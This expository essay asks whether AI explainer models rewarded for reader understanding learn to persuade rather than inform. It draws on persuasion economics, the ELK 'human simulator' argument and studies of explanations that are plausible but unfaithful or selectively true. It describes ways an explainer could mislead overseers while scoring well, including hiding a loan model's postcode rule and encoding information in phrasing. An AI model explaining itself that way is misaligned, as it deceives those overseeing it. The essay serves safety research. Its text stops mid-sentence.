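# Can explainer models rewarded for human understanding learn to persuade rather than inform?

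## What it means to reward an explainer for being understood

An explainer model is an AI model that describes, in ordinary language, what another AI model, the *target model*, is doing inside. The *reader* is whoever receives the description and forms beliefs from it, and may be a person or another model standing in for one. Explainer and target can be the same model in two roles, as when a chatbot answers a medical question and then gives its reasons. Developers can train an explainer by reward. They have it write many explanations, score them, and adjust it so that texts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. An explanation is meant to help somebody understand, so an obvious thing to score is how well the reader understands the target model afterwards. But this training favours anything that raises the score, and things other than a true account of the target model might raise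 it too.

Suppose a bank has a model that approves or refuses loan applications. It decides 95% of cases by the applicant's income and the other 5% by the applicant's postcode. One explainer outputs "it uses income". Another gives both rules and how often each applies. The first explanation is true, and a reader who relies on it will guess most of the decisions correctly, but that reader won't know that some people are refused a loan because of where they live.

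Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it correctly describes what produced the target model's behaviour, and *plausible* if it seems right to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, criticised much of the field for conflating the two. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give that judge. They also argued that people cannot assess faithfulness by inspecting an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. They proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since every explanation approximates the model and so loses something. On that view, "it uses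 income" is fairly faithful but incomplete.

The loan example stipulates the true rule, but nobody knows the true rule for a real language model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, describes validating faithfulness as an open problem because all the tests are proxies, rest on different assumptions, and can give different results across tasks or models. So a developer who wants faithful explanations has to reward something measurable instead of faithfulness itself.

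### Four things a reward can measure

Prediction comes closest to an exam. The reader gets an explanation and an input and must guess the target model's output, whether or not that output is the right answer. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, called this forward simulation, and *simulatability* is how well a reader can do it after reading the explanation. (Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, had used the word for something stricter: a model simple enough for a person to step through its whole calculation in reasonable time.)

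The reader has to be tested on inputs that the explanation doesn't discuss. Otherwise the explanation can give away the answer, a fault that researchers call *label leakage*, and the reader can get a perfect score without learning anything about how the model works. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) therefore scores the reader's guesses on other inputs. It measures separately whether the explanation lets the reader infer anything about those inputs and whether the inferences are correct.

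Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure the gain over having no explanation. They show a predictor model one question with the target's answer and ask what the target will answer to a closely related question, once without the target's explanation and once with it. Their score, normalised simulatability gain, is

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

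or the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. It is 1 when the explanation makes prediction perfect, 0 when it adds nothing, and negative when it misleads. Mayne and colleagues use this to evaluate models. *Self-CTRL* (2026) goes further and turns a reader's predictions into a training objective. Where the reader gives probabilities instead of a single guess, a proper scoring rule can do the marking: a payment under which reporting one's true belief earns the most on average.

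Researchers can also reward an explainer for text that preserves the target model's internal state. At each layer and each position in a text, a language model represents its state as a long list of numbers called an *activation*. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one model to describe an activation in words and a second to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. They reward the first model according to how accurate the reconstruction is. This training doesn't require a person to understand the description, and it doesn't explicitly reward faithfulness.

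Approval is simpler to collect. Someone picks the better of two explanations or rates a single one, and that judgment is the reward. Asking readers whether they understood is simpler still. *I-CEE* (2023), a study of explanations for image classifiers, collected both predictions and self-reports from the same participants. They picked the bird species that the model might choose for a picture and rated their agreement, on a seven-point scale, with "I understood the explanations within the context of this study".

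In practice these measures give different results. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) ran simulation tests on five explanation methods and found that users' ratings of an explanation's quality did not predict how much it helped them simulate the model. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, reports a case in which explanations of a transparent model improved people's measured understanding but did not significantly change how well they thought they understood. It also discusses the illusion of explanatory depth, which is laypeople's tendency to overrate their grasp of complex systems.

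Some disagreement between the measures is to be expected because they compare explanations with different things. Predictions are compared with what the target model does, and rebuilt activations with real ones. Approval and felt understanding aren't checked against anything outside the reader. Someone who already thinks that banks lend on income will like the explanation "it uses income" and feel enlightened, and may find the full account fussy. Predictions on new loan applications do expose the missing postcode rule, but only in the few cases where the rule applies.

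### Where the worry comes from

Lipton warned early on that a developer who tunes explanations to satisfy subjective demands might, "deliberately or not", end up with an algorithm that presents misleading but plausible ones. He compared this to university admissions, where officials credit a decision to an applicant's "leadership" or "originality" and those words can hide racial or gender discrimination.

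In *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, Herman (2017) describes how human evaluation can come to reward persuasion. Herman calls an explanation strategy *descriptive* if it matches the underlying model as closely as its format allows, such as a decision tree of at most ten levels. A *persuasive* strategy gives up some of that match, often to suit the user's preferences, knowledge or expectations. People understand and trust a model more readily when it fits what they already expect. So when their expectations are wrong, past some point human evaluation rewards explanations for matching the error, even as they become less faithful to the model. This can happen without anyone intending it, because researchers publish the methods that score best with users, others build on those methods, and the bias accumulates. The paper is a position paper and reports no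 experiment. Its category of persuasion is also very wide, and includes cutting a forty-level decision tree down to ten levels so that a person can read it.

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that an explainer that optimizes for plausibility has a different goal from its reader, who wants to understand how the model decided. In the paper's hypothetical example, one component selects words from a film review and a second classifies the review using those words alone. The review calls the film an interesting history of Iran and is disappointed only by its length. The first component has learned a correlation between "Iran" and bad reviews, which determines the verdict; replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would flip it. But the component was trained to imitate the reasons people give, and people avoid giving a country as a reason.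 It therefore passes on "disappointed", the second component classifies the review as negative, and the user sees an innocent mistake. In the same way, the explanation "It uses income" could hide a model's reliance on postcode.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) contains the argument that most resembles the training of an explainer. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond. One part, the predictor, forecasts what the security camera will show after a series of actions. Some series end with the diamond gone and the camera rigged to show it still in place. To forecast that footage correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations, so the proposal adds a reporter, trained to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. The predictor corresponds to the target model and the reporter to the explainer. People provide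 the training answers, in situations simple enough that they can tell what happened.

Two different kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A *direct translator* puts what the predictor represents into human terms, which gives the answer a person should believe. A *human simulator* predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer. As long as the people who label the data are right, both reporters give the same answers and earn the same scores. But if a thief rigs the camera, the translator reports the theft while the simulator reports that the diamond is safe. If the labellers make mistakes during training, the simulator scores higher than the translator because it reproduces those mistakes.

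The labellers could be replaced by an auditor who has never thought to check postcodes. If the bank's model refused an applicant because of their postcode, the translator would give the postcode as the reason, but the simulator would give income, because that is the reason the auditor would have given.

This argument assumes less than Herman's, which requires a reader with mistaken expectations. Here the score fails to tell the two reporters apart even when the reader is right about every training example. But Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious whether training would produce the simulator or the other reporter. They reject a training method as soon as they can describe any coherent case in which it fails. That is a sensible way to look for a guarantee, but it gives no estimate of how often the failure happens.

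Many entrants to a later prize competition proposed rewarding the reporter for being useful to a second AI, most commonly for helping it guess the predictor's activations. This is close to the recovery reward described above. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* objected that a reporter could convey the information through its phrasing and syntax, so a high score would not be evidence that its answers were true.

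### When a higher score means persuasion

Herman's sense of "persuasive" is too broad to be much use as a criticism, since nearly every readable explanation simplifies. A narrower test is whether training raises the explainer's score without making its statements, or the reader's resulting beliefs, more accurate. If so, training has made the explainer more persuasive but no more informative, whether or not the explainer intends this. The test requires a measure of truth separate from the reward, and it must specify what the explanation is supposed to be true of.

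A fictional case from Jacovi and Goldberg shows why. A system highlights random content words in the input when its answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions with the system than without it. They have learned something true about when the model is right, but everything the highlights imply about how it reasons is false.

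An explanation can also go wrong in several ways. "It uses income and repayment history" is a false statement about the loan model. "It uses income" is true but leaves out the postcode rule, which misleads a reader who assumes that income decides every case. Every explanation omits something, so whether an omission matters depends on what the reader infers from it and whether that inference affects anything important. A false belief is something the reader ends up with, such as the conviction that an applicant's address can never matter. Even the full account could leave a false belief if the reader took it to mean that postcode counts for a little in every decision.

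False statements do not always produce false beliefs either. The activation descriptions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues study contain *confabulations*, false specific claims that may still fit the general theme. Given a text about a historical dynasty, a description might name a king the text never mentions. A reader who knows that such details can be false, and reads only for themes, can still form correct beliefs.

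Average predictive scores can hide such failures. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of related questions, without training any of them to explain. Every model's explanations helped predictors on average, by 11% to 37% on a normalised measure. Yet for 5% to 15% of explanations, all five predictor models made the wrong prediction after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures. With the sexes swapped, it swerved, although anyone who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would stay on course again.

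The same text can also inform one reader and mislead another. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested explanations from trained models on five machine readers of different strength. The explanations made confident, specific, and often wrong claims about what would change the target's behaviour. These explanations improved the weak readers' predictions but worsened the strong readers' predictions. A developer who tested only with a weak reader would have concluded that the explanations worked.

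### The kinds of evidence

Theory can partly answer how far training pushes explainers this way. Economists who study persuasion and information design work out what a sender with a given payoff will disclose to a given kind of reader. Their results are exact, but they describe the best a sender could do, which a training run may never reach. Experiments that train explainers on the predictions or reconstructions of machine readers show what training produces in practice. However, a machine reader may resemble a person only loosely and, as *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) argues, can bypass the explanation altogether.

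Other experiments train models to win a judge's approval, the setting closest to Herman's argument. Studies of human readers test whether people can tell an informative explanation from a misleading one. Unless the explanations come from models trained on feedback from such readers, these studies can show that people can be misled, but not that training would lead a model to mislead them. A last group of experiments adds an opponent or a verifier rewarded for exposing false or incomplete claims. These experiments are more relevant to possible remedies than to how common the problem is.

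## Persuasion theory for a fully rational reader

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that persuasion can work even on a reader who is neither careless nor too trusting. The reader in its economic model knows exactly how the persuader chooses what to disclose and draws the correct conclusion from every message. This reader can still make the decision the persuader prefers far more often than a fully informed reader would. The paper's examples are prosecutors, lobbyists and sellers, but the model also fits an explainer and its reader almost unchanged.

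### An explainer rewarded for approval

Suppose a reader has to approve or reject a target model, and the right decision depends on whether the rule the model follows is sound. Economists call this kind of unknown fact the *state*. Before reading anything, the reader thinks the rule is sound with probability 0.3, the *prior*. A right decision (approving a sound model or rejecting an unsound one) is worth 1 to the reader and a wrong one 0, so the reader approves if the probability of soundness is above 0.5. At exactly 0.5 both decisions are equally good, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the reader approves.

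The explainer can find out whether the rule is sound. It has a *disclosure policy*, a rule that sets how likely it is to produce each message in each state. Write $\pi(m \mid \text{sound})$ for the probability of message $m$ when the rule is sound. The reader knows this policy. The policy is also fixed in advance, so the explainer cannot switch to a better-paid message once the state is known, and economists call this *commitment*. After reading $m$, the reader applies Bayes' rule and arrives at a new probability of soundness, the *posterior*:

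$$\mu_m = \frac{0.3\,\pi(m \mid \text{sound})}{0.3\,\pi(m \mid \text{sound}) + 0.7\,\pi(m \mid \text{unsound})}$$

Under any policy, the posteriors average to the prior when each is weighted by how often its message appears. A policy that sometimes makes the reader more confident must therefore make the reader less confident at other times. Kamenica and Gentzkow call the averaging condition *Bayes plausibility* and prove that it is the only limit, because any set of posteriors that meets it can be produced by some policy. Choosing a policy then means choosing a set of posteriors, and how often each occurs, so that their weighted average is 0.3.

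Suppose the developer rewards the explainer with 1 when the reader approves and 0 otherwise, whether or not the rule is sound. An explainer that discloses nothing earns 0, because the reader's belief stays at 0.3 and the reader rejects. One that always tells the truth earns 0.3 on average. The best policy is to say "sound" whenever the rule is sound, and with probability 3/7 when it is not. The message "sound" then appears with probability $0.3 + 0.7 \times 3/7 = 0.6$. The rule is sound in half of those cases, so the posterior is exactly 0.5 and the reader approves. The message "unsound" appears in the other 40% of cases and lowers the posterior to 0. The average posterior is $0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.3$, which must equal the prior.

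So approval rises from 0 to 60%, although the reader knows that only 30% of such rules are sound and that the developer trained the explainer to win approval. No policy does better, because the reader approves a rule only when the posterior probability that it is sound is at least 0.5. These posteriors must average 0.3, so the approval rate can be at most 0.3/0.5, or 60%. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that a sender who cannot commit to a policy never gains more than one who can, so no way of communicating with this reader can raise approval above 60%.

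Under this policy, the reader is certain of being right when making the decision that rewards the explainer least, but has only just enough evidence when approving. This pattern holds fairly generally in their model. Here, it means that "unsound" is always true and "sound" is false half the time. The reader decides correctly in 70% of cases, the same as if they had rejected everything unread. Training that moved an explainer from the truthful policy to this one would double its reward while making both its statements and the reader's beliefs less accurate.

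### The shape of the reward

To see which rewards have this effect, let $v(\mu)$ be the explainer's expected reward when the reader has posterior $\mu$ and acts on it. Under the approval reward, $v$ is 0 when $\mu$ is below 0.5 and 1 when it is at or above 0.5. A policy that splits the prior into two posteriors earns the weighted average of $v$ at those posteriors. On a graph of $v$, this average is the height, at the prior, of the straight line joining the two points. The explainer's maximum expected reward is the greatest height any such line reaches at the prior.

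Doing this for every possible prior traces a curve called the *concave closure* of $v$, which looks like a string pulled tight over the graph. For the approval reward, it rises as $2\mu$ until $\mu = 0.5$ and stays at 1 after that, so at $\mu = 0.3$ it equals 0.6. The explainer gains from persuasion exactly when the concave closure is above $v$ at the prior.

The shape of $v$ often determines which policy is best. If $v$ is concave (bending downwards), no split helps, so the explainer does best by disclosing nothing. Full disclosure is best if $v$ is convex (bending upwards), because it spreads the posteriors as far apart as possible. An explainer whose reward is the reader's confidence in the target earns 0.3 under every policy, since confidence always averages to 0.3. If the reward levels off as confidence grows, as a trust rating might, disclosing nothing is best. For example, with a reward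 of $\sqrt{\mu}$, the explainer earns about 0.55 by disclosing nothing and 0.30 by disclosing everything.

Suppose instead that the developer rewards accurate belief. The reader states a probability $q$ that the rule is sound, somebody establishes the truth ($\theta = 1$ for sound, $\theta = 0$ for unsound), and the explainer receives $-(q-\theta)^2$. A reader who states their actual posterior gives the explainer an expected reward of

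$$v(\mu) = -\mu(1-\mu)^2 - (1-\mu)\mu^2 = -\mu(1-\mu)$$

This curve is convex, with its low point at 0.5, where the reader is least certain. Disclosing nothing earns $-0.3 \times 0.7 = -0.21$, and the persuasive policy earns $0.6 \times (-0.25) + 0.4 \times 0 = -0.15$. Full disclosure earns 0, so it now does better than the persuasive policy, which was best under the approval reward.

Squared error is one of the proper scoring rules, which reward honest forecasts, and all of them produce convex curves. For any fixed forecast, the expected score is a straight-line function of the true belief. The curve shows the expected score of the best forecast at each belief, so it follows the upper edge of these lines, which is convex. If the true belief is always the only best forecast, the rule is strictly proper, the curve has no straight segments, and full disclosure is the only best policy. The logarithmic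 score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to what turned out to be true, is also strictly proper.

| Reward to the explainer | No disclosure | Persuasive policy | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader approves | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Reader's guess is right | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1 |
| Squared error of belief | −0.21 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Logarithmic score of belief | −0.61 | −0.42 | 0 |

A plain right-or-wrong score does not reward every explanation that informs the reader. The reader guesses the more likely state, so $v(\mu)$ is the larger of $\mu$ and $1-\mu$, two straight lines that meet at 0.5. This function is convex, so full disclosure is still a best policy. But an explanation that only moves the reader's belief along one of the lines gains nothing on average. Suppose an explanation moves the reader from 0.3 to 0.2 half the time and to 0.4 the other half. The reader has learned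 something, and the average squared-error score improves from −0.21 to −0.20. The average right-or-wrong score stays at 0.70 because the reader guesses "unsound" in every case.

Simulation tests usually score only whether the reader's best guess is correct. If a full account of the bank's loan model would raise the reader's estimate of a certain applicant's chance of refusal from 5% to 40%, the best guess would still be that the bank approves the loan, so that part of the account would add nothing to the score. The normalised gain that Mayne and colleagues compute has the same weakness because it is calculated from the accuracy of single guesses.

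Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that for any policy, another policy can achieve the same reward with messages that only recommend an action. If the reader's answer is scored as right or wrong, the message "guess refused" gets the same reward as a full explanation. This also holds for stricter scores, because the recommended action is then a probability, such as "say 40%". So no score of the reader's answer to one question can by itself make the explainer give a reason. Testing the reader on other inputs guards against label leakage, where the explainer gives away the answer without explaining it.

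If the developer mixes the two kinds of reward, the explainer might earn 1 for approval minus $\lambda$ times the squared error. The persuasive policy then earns $0.6 - 0.15\lambda$ and full disclosure earns 0.3, so full disclosure earns more only if $\lambda$ is above 2. Below that, the accuracy term has no effect on the best policy, and the explainer still calls 3/7 of the unsound rules "sound". A developer who added a modest accuracy term and saw no improvement could easily conclude that accuracy terms don't work, when this one was too small.

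### Whether a trained model can commit

Commitment is a strong assumption for a human prosecutor, who may be tempted to hide an unfavourable result. Kamenica and Gentzkow defend it by pointing to settings where it nearly holds. American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, researchers register clinical trials before enrolling anyone, and a school can choose a coarse grading policy before it sees any student's work.

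An explainer whose developer has stopped training it resembles the school. Its weights determine how likely each text is for each input, and they don't change when a particular answer would be to its disadvantage. The reader still has to know the policy, and could learn it from a published record. To produce the record, somebody would run the explainer on target models whose rules are known and report how often it called sound models "sound" and how often it called unsound models "sound". A reader who saw the figures 100% and 43% would know everything the theory requires. The record is a good substitute for knowing the policy only as long as the developer doesn't retrain the explainer afterwards and the explainer behaves in real use as it did on the test cases.

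Economists have studied which records make a sender credible when only concern for its future reputation binds it. *Persuasion for the Long-Run* (Best and Quigley, 2016) models a sender who faces a series of short-lived receivers, with noisy evidence about what the sender knew coming out after each round. The sender can get the payoff it would get if it could commit to a policy only if the best such policy is "honest". A later version in the *Journal of Political Economy*, *Persuasion for the long run*, shows, however, that records that publish coarse summary statistics, as many websites do, can support the full Bayesian-persuasion outcome without loss. *Dynamic cheap talk without feedback* lists other substitutes for commitment, including statistical tests such as calibration, which checks whether things that a forecaster calls 70% likely happen 70% of the time. For an explainer model, the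 party with a reputation to protect is the developer, who can replace the model.

A credible record does not always help the reader, though. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (Kamenica and Lin, 2024) solves the 0.3 example without commitment and finds only one outcome, in which the receiver ignores the sender and always decides against it. Publishing the record of an explainer trained for approval could therefore raise approvals from 0 to 60% while the reader's decisions stayed right only 70% of the time. The record makes the explainer believable enough to persuade, but only changing its reward would make it informative.

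Kamenica and Lin's main theorem is that, except in coincidental cases, commitment benefits a sender if and only if randomising does. In the example, the explainer randomises by calling an unsound rule "sound" with probability 3/7. The school example suggests that a developer could not prevent this by switching off the random sampling in the explainer's text generation. A school grades unfairly, in Kamenica and Lin's sense, if it gives different grades to students who are alike in every relevant way. An explainer could similarly call an unsound rule "sound" whenever some irrelevant detail of the target took a certain value. If the detail took that value in 3/7 of the unsound cases, the effect on the reader would be the same as with random sampling.

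Requiring the explainer to show genuine evidence doesn't remove the problem either. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025), a sender can run experiments in private and disclose only the results it likes. The receiver can verify what the sender discloses but doesn't know how many experiments there were. The sender can do as well as it could with full commitment if it can always run at least one experiment and the receiver has some response bad enough to deter deviations. The second condition is always met when the explainer is rewarded for approval.

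Suppose an explainer runs two independent tests on the target. Each test passes every sound rule, and passes an unsound one with probability 0.244. The explainer shows the reader a passing result if it has one. An unsound rule then gets at least one pass with probability $1 - 0.756^2$, which is 3/7 again. Every result shown is real and the reader allows for the selection, but the approval rate is still 60%.

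### Messages without commitment

Without commitment, messages become what economists call *cheap talk*. They cost nothing, nobody can verify them, and the sender picks whichever pays most once it knows the state. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much information gets through. (Their existence theorem is correct, but Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, had to repair its proof.)

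Suppose the state is the target model's reliability $\omega$, which is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1. The reader chooses an estimate $a$ and loses $(a-\omega)^2$. The explainer loses $(a-\omega-b)^2$ with $b = 1/20$, so its loss is smallest when the reader overestimates the reliability by 0.05. Raters who slightly prefer flattering accounts of the model could produce a reward like this.

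An explainer cannot communicate exact numbers in equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own behaviour. If the reader took the numbers at face value, the explainer would gain by adding 0.05. If the reader expected that and subtracted 0.05, the explainer would gain by adding 0.10, and so on. Vague categories are more stable, because moving up a whole category would raise the reader's estimate so far that the explainer's reward would fall.

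A reader who learns only that $\omega$ lies in some interval takes the interval's midpoint as the estimate. At the boundary $t$ between two intervals, the explainer must get the same reward from either message, so its preferred estimate $t + b$ must lie halfway between the two midpoints. Each interval must therefore be $4b = 0.2$ longer than the one below it. Three intervals fit, with lengths 2/15, 5/15 and 8/15 and boundaries at about 0.13 and 0.47. Four do not fit, because the increments alone would add up to $0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2$, which exceeds the total length of 1. So an explainer with this small bias can tell the reader at most whether $\omega$ is low, middling or high.

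Those three words still help the reader, whose expected squared error is 0.083 with no information, 0.023 with two intervals and 0.016 with three. But the same explainer would reveal everything if it could commit to a policy in advance. Wolitzky (2024) points out in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course that the sender's expected loss in this example is the variance that remains after the message, plus $b^2$. The second term is the same under every policy, so a committed explainer maximises its reward by leaving the reader with no uncertainty, and the bias does harm here only because the explainer cannot commit.

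In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models play this game as the theory describes. They argue that cheap talk describes such advisors better than Bayesian persuasion, because the advisors cannot commit to a policy that outsiders can verify. They gave eight models the state, the bias and the payoff rule and asked each for a message. The models revealed between 1.8 and 4.5 times as much as the most informative equilibrium allows. Most announced the true state plus their bias, so a reader who knows this can subtract the bias to recover the state. Instructing the models to maximise their payoff made almost no difference. The reasoning models were capable of the strategic answer, since they stated a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages once told how many intervals the equilibrium has. Nobody trained these models on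 the payoff, so the experiment indicates how an explainer might behave before training but provides little evidence about where training would lead.

*The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) offers the most direct theory on that question. The sender is a simple reinforcement learner that keeps a running estimate of the reward for each message in each state and usually sends the message with the highest estimate. The receiver knows the sender's current policy and responds to it perfectly. Occasionally the sender tries a random message. The receiver can't tell that it is a trial, so it interprets the message according to the existing policy. The sender therefore learns what reward a message gets under the current interpretation, but never what reward it would get if the receiver knew the policy had changed. Calvano and colleagues conclude that such training can only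 produce cheap talk.

That complicates the case for treating a finished explainer as committed. Its policy is fixed once it is in use, but training didn't search for the policy that works best once readers know it. A developer could still run such a search unintentionally by training several explainers, letting readers get used to each, and keeping the one that gets the most approvals.

### When nobody listens

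Every cheap-talk game has a *babbling* equilibrium, in which the messages carry no information and the reader ignores them. It exists even when the two sides have the same interests. Suppose an explainer with the squared-error reward writes the same text for every target. The reader is right to ignore it and keeps the prior of 0.3, and both score −0.21. While the reader ignores the messages, the explainer would earn no more by writing informative ones. Commitment rules this out, because the announced policy gives the messages their meaning.

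Training seems to escape babbling fairly well when interests coincide. Calvano and colleagues prove that any outcome their learner settles into delivers at least 98% of the possible benefit in their baseline case, even if the learner starts from an uninformative policy. But the learner generally stops short of full disclosure because of the random experimentation. The receiver knows that any message might be a trial, so it reacts cautiously. The learner then gains by exaggerating to offset this caution, and the most extreme states end up sharing a message.

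When the sender is biased, the learner simulated by Calvano and colleagues never settles. It uses a single message for all the high states and an almost fully revealing code for the lower ones, and it keeps inflating that code. Sender and receiver both do better in the simulations than in the best equilibrium that Crawford and Sobel found. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), a survey linking game theory to reinforcement learning, holds that an informative protocol will not survive training unless it is an equilibrium. The simulations agree in a narrow sense, since no particular code lasts, but the messages still carry information. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that such a simple learner may be a poor guide to larger systems.

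Explainers built from language models have another advantage, which is that the reader already knows what their words mean. Wolitzky describes results by Chen, Kartik and Sobel in which the most informative equilibrium is easier to select if there is a small chance that the sender is honest and the receiver believes the message, or if lying slightly lowers the sender's payoff. The shared meanings of ordinary English may help to select informative explanations in a similar way, though nobody has proved this for a model with billions of parameters.

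### What the case for scoring rules assumes

The result that a strictly proper score leads to full disclosure assumes that the score is the explainer's whole reward and that somebody can establish the truth. Since nobody knows a real language model's true rule, developers instead score predictions of the model's outputs. The state in the theory is then the set of outputs on the test inputs, so full disclosure covers only those outputs. If no test applicant lives in an affected postcode, an explainer can leave out the postcode rule without lowering its score.

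Kamenica and Gentzkow define the state as the most informative signal the sender can generate, so "full" disclosure means revealing only what the sender can find out. An explainer with poor access to the target's workings can disclose everything it has and still leave the reader largely ignorant.

The theory also doesn't require the statements to be true as ordinary English. An explainer could say "unsound" for every sound rule and "sound" for every unsound one. A reader who knows this policy would reverse the labels, reach posteriors of 1 and 0, and give the explainer a perfect score. Someone who read the same explanations without knowing the policy would be wrong every time. A high score from a practised reader is therefore stronger evidence that the reader got the information than that the text is faithful.

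The argument depends mainly on the reader knowing the explainer's policy and updating by Bayes' rule. If either condition fails, the posteriors need not average to the prior, and neither the 60% ceiling nor the argument from convexity holds. A reader who took the word "sound" at face value would approve every time an explainer used it. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) takes its framework from Bayesian persuasion but uses a different kind of reader. Cheng and You used reinforcement learning to train one language model, the sender, to shift the stance of another, the receiver, on debate topics. The receiver's parameters stayed fixed, so it could not learn how the sender's policy was changing. A sender with three billion parameters achieved persuasion gains comparable to those of much larger models, and the improvement carried over to other receivers.

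## Persuasion theory for trusting, biased and busy readers

An explainer rewarded by a strictly proper scoring rule does best by disclosing everything if its reader knows how it chooses its messages, updates by Bayes' rule and can absorb any amount of detail. Few readers meet these conditions. Some take statements at face value, some believe whatever account fits the examples they see, and others lose track of long explanations or discount the probabilities they read. Any of these habits can make a partial or false account score better than a full and true one, even if the developer rewards only accurate belief.

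### Selected facts and trusting readers

In the two-state example, an accuracy reward works even when the reader is trusting. The explainer gets a perfect score by calling sound rules "sound" and unsound ones "unsound", because the reader believes it. Problems start when the explainer has room to report only part of what it knows, because the reader must then guess the rest.

*Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) studies an algorithm that has access to every feature of a case and shows a human reader at most $k$ of them. Every value shown is true, and the algorithm's designer and the reader both want to minimise the reader's errors. A *sophisticated* reader knows the selection rule and accounts for it, as a Bayesian would. A *naive* reader is trusting, and updates on the values but ignores why they were selected.

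A rule for choosing what to show can work perfectly for a sophisticated reader and still badly mislead a naive one. Suppose a case has two features, the first equal to 0 or 1 and the second to 0 or 101, and all four combinations are equally likely. The algorithm may show only one feature. It shows the first if the two add up to an odd number, and the second otherwise. A sophisticated reader can always work out the hidden value. For example, if the algorithm shows a first feature of 1, the total must be odd, so the second feature must be 0. A naive reader who sees the same 1 guesses 50.5 for the second feature, halfway between the two possibilities. The average squared error is 0 for the sophisticated reader and about 1,275 for the naive one. Always showing the second feature would have cut the naive reader's error to 0.25. With larger odd numbers in place of 101, the gap grows without limit.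 Guo and Spiess show that using a rule designed for naive readers on sophisticated ones can also increase error without limit.

An explainer and a reader that are trained together could gradually develop a code like this. The code would mislead new readers, as swapping the words "sound" and "unsound" would, even though every statement in it would be true.

Guo and Spiess also prove that finding the best rule for sophisticated readers is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. This holds even if the features are yes-or-no and the algorithm shows only one. For naive readers, a program can try every small set of features, which is manageable if $k$ is fixed. They therefore recommend designing for naive readers. That seems right for any explanation with a wide audience, since the developer can't know how much each reader has worked out about the selection.

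But a true statement can make a naive reader's beliefs worse. Suppose some other target model relies on income alone in a third of its decisions, on postcode alone in another third, and on neither in the rest. In a case where neither mattered, the explainer has room for one statement. "Income played no part" is true, but it makes a naive reader raise the probability that postcode mattered from 1/3 to 1/2. The reader's total squared error is then 1/4. If the explainer had written nothing, it would have been $1/9 + 1/9 = 2/9$, which is slightly better. (The numbers are from an example by Guo and Spiess. Room for a second statement would remove the problem.)

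They found the same effect in survey data on 1,521 homes around Minneapolis. A simulated naive reader estimated each home's price and other features from the ones the algorithm showed. The loss was scaled so that showing nothing gives 1. It was 0.236 when the algorithm showed all 43 features other than the price, and 0.160 when it showed ten picked separately for each home. With no limit on the number of features, the algorithm stopped when another would make the estimates worse. It then showed a median of 25, and the loss fell to 0.132.

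Guo and Spiess attribute this to weakly relevant features, which add noise to the reader's estimate of the price. But the algorithm also has access to the actual price when it selects features. If a home is cheap for its size, the algorithm can leave out facts that would make the reader guess too high. The reader then estimates the price more accurately from a one-sided set of facts. As Guo and Spiess acknowledge, a designer with a different aim could use the same freedom to deceive readers while showing them only true values.

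### Accounts that fit the examples on display

Explanations often come with examples, and an account that makes sense of the examples is easy to believe. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021) builds a theory on this idea. The persuader offers an interpretation of data that the reader can see, but can't hide or alter the data. The interpretation specifies how likely those data were in each possible state of the world. The reader has a default interpretation and drops it if the persuader's makes the data at least as likely. This reader doesn't ask what the persuader stands to gain, or how many interpretations the persuader tried first.

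In their main example, an entrepreneur's first two companies failed and the next three succeeded. An investor who initially considers every success rate equally likely assumes, correctly, that the rate has stayed the same. This gives the next company a 57% chance of success. The entrepreneur claims that everything changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies count, which raises the chance to 80%. The investor adopts this false interpretation because the record is more probable under it (8.3%) than under the true one (1.7%).

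There is a limit to what a persuader can achieve this way. Write $\mu_0(\omega)$ for the reader's prior probability of state $\omega$, and $\pi(h \mid \omega)$ for the probability that the interpretation gives to the data $h$ in that state. The interpretation's *fit*, $F$, is the overall probability it gives to the data, which is the average of $\pi(h \mid \omega)$ weighted by the prior. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is

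$$\mu(\omega) = \frac{\pi(h \mid \omega)\,\mu_0(\omega)}{F}$$

Since $\pi(h \mid \omega)$ is a probability, it can't exceed 1. Therefore

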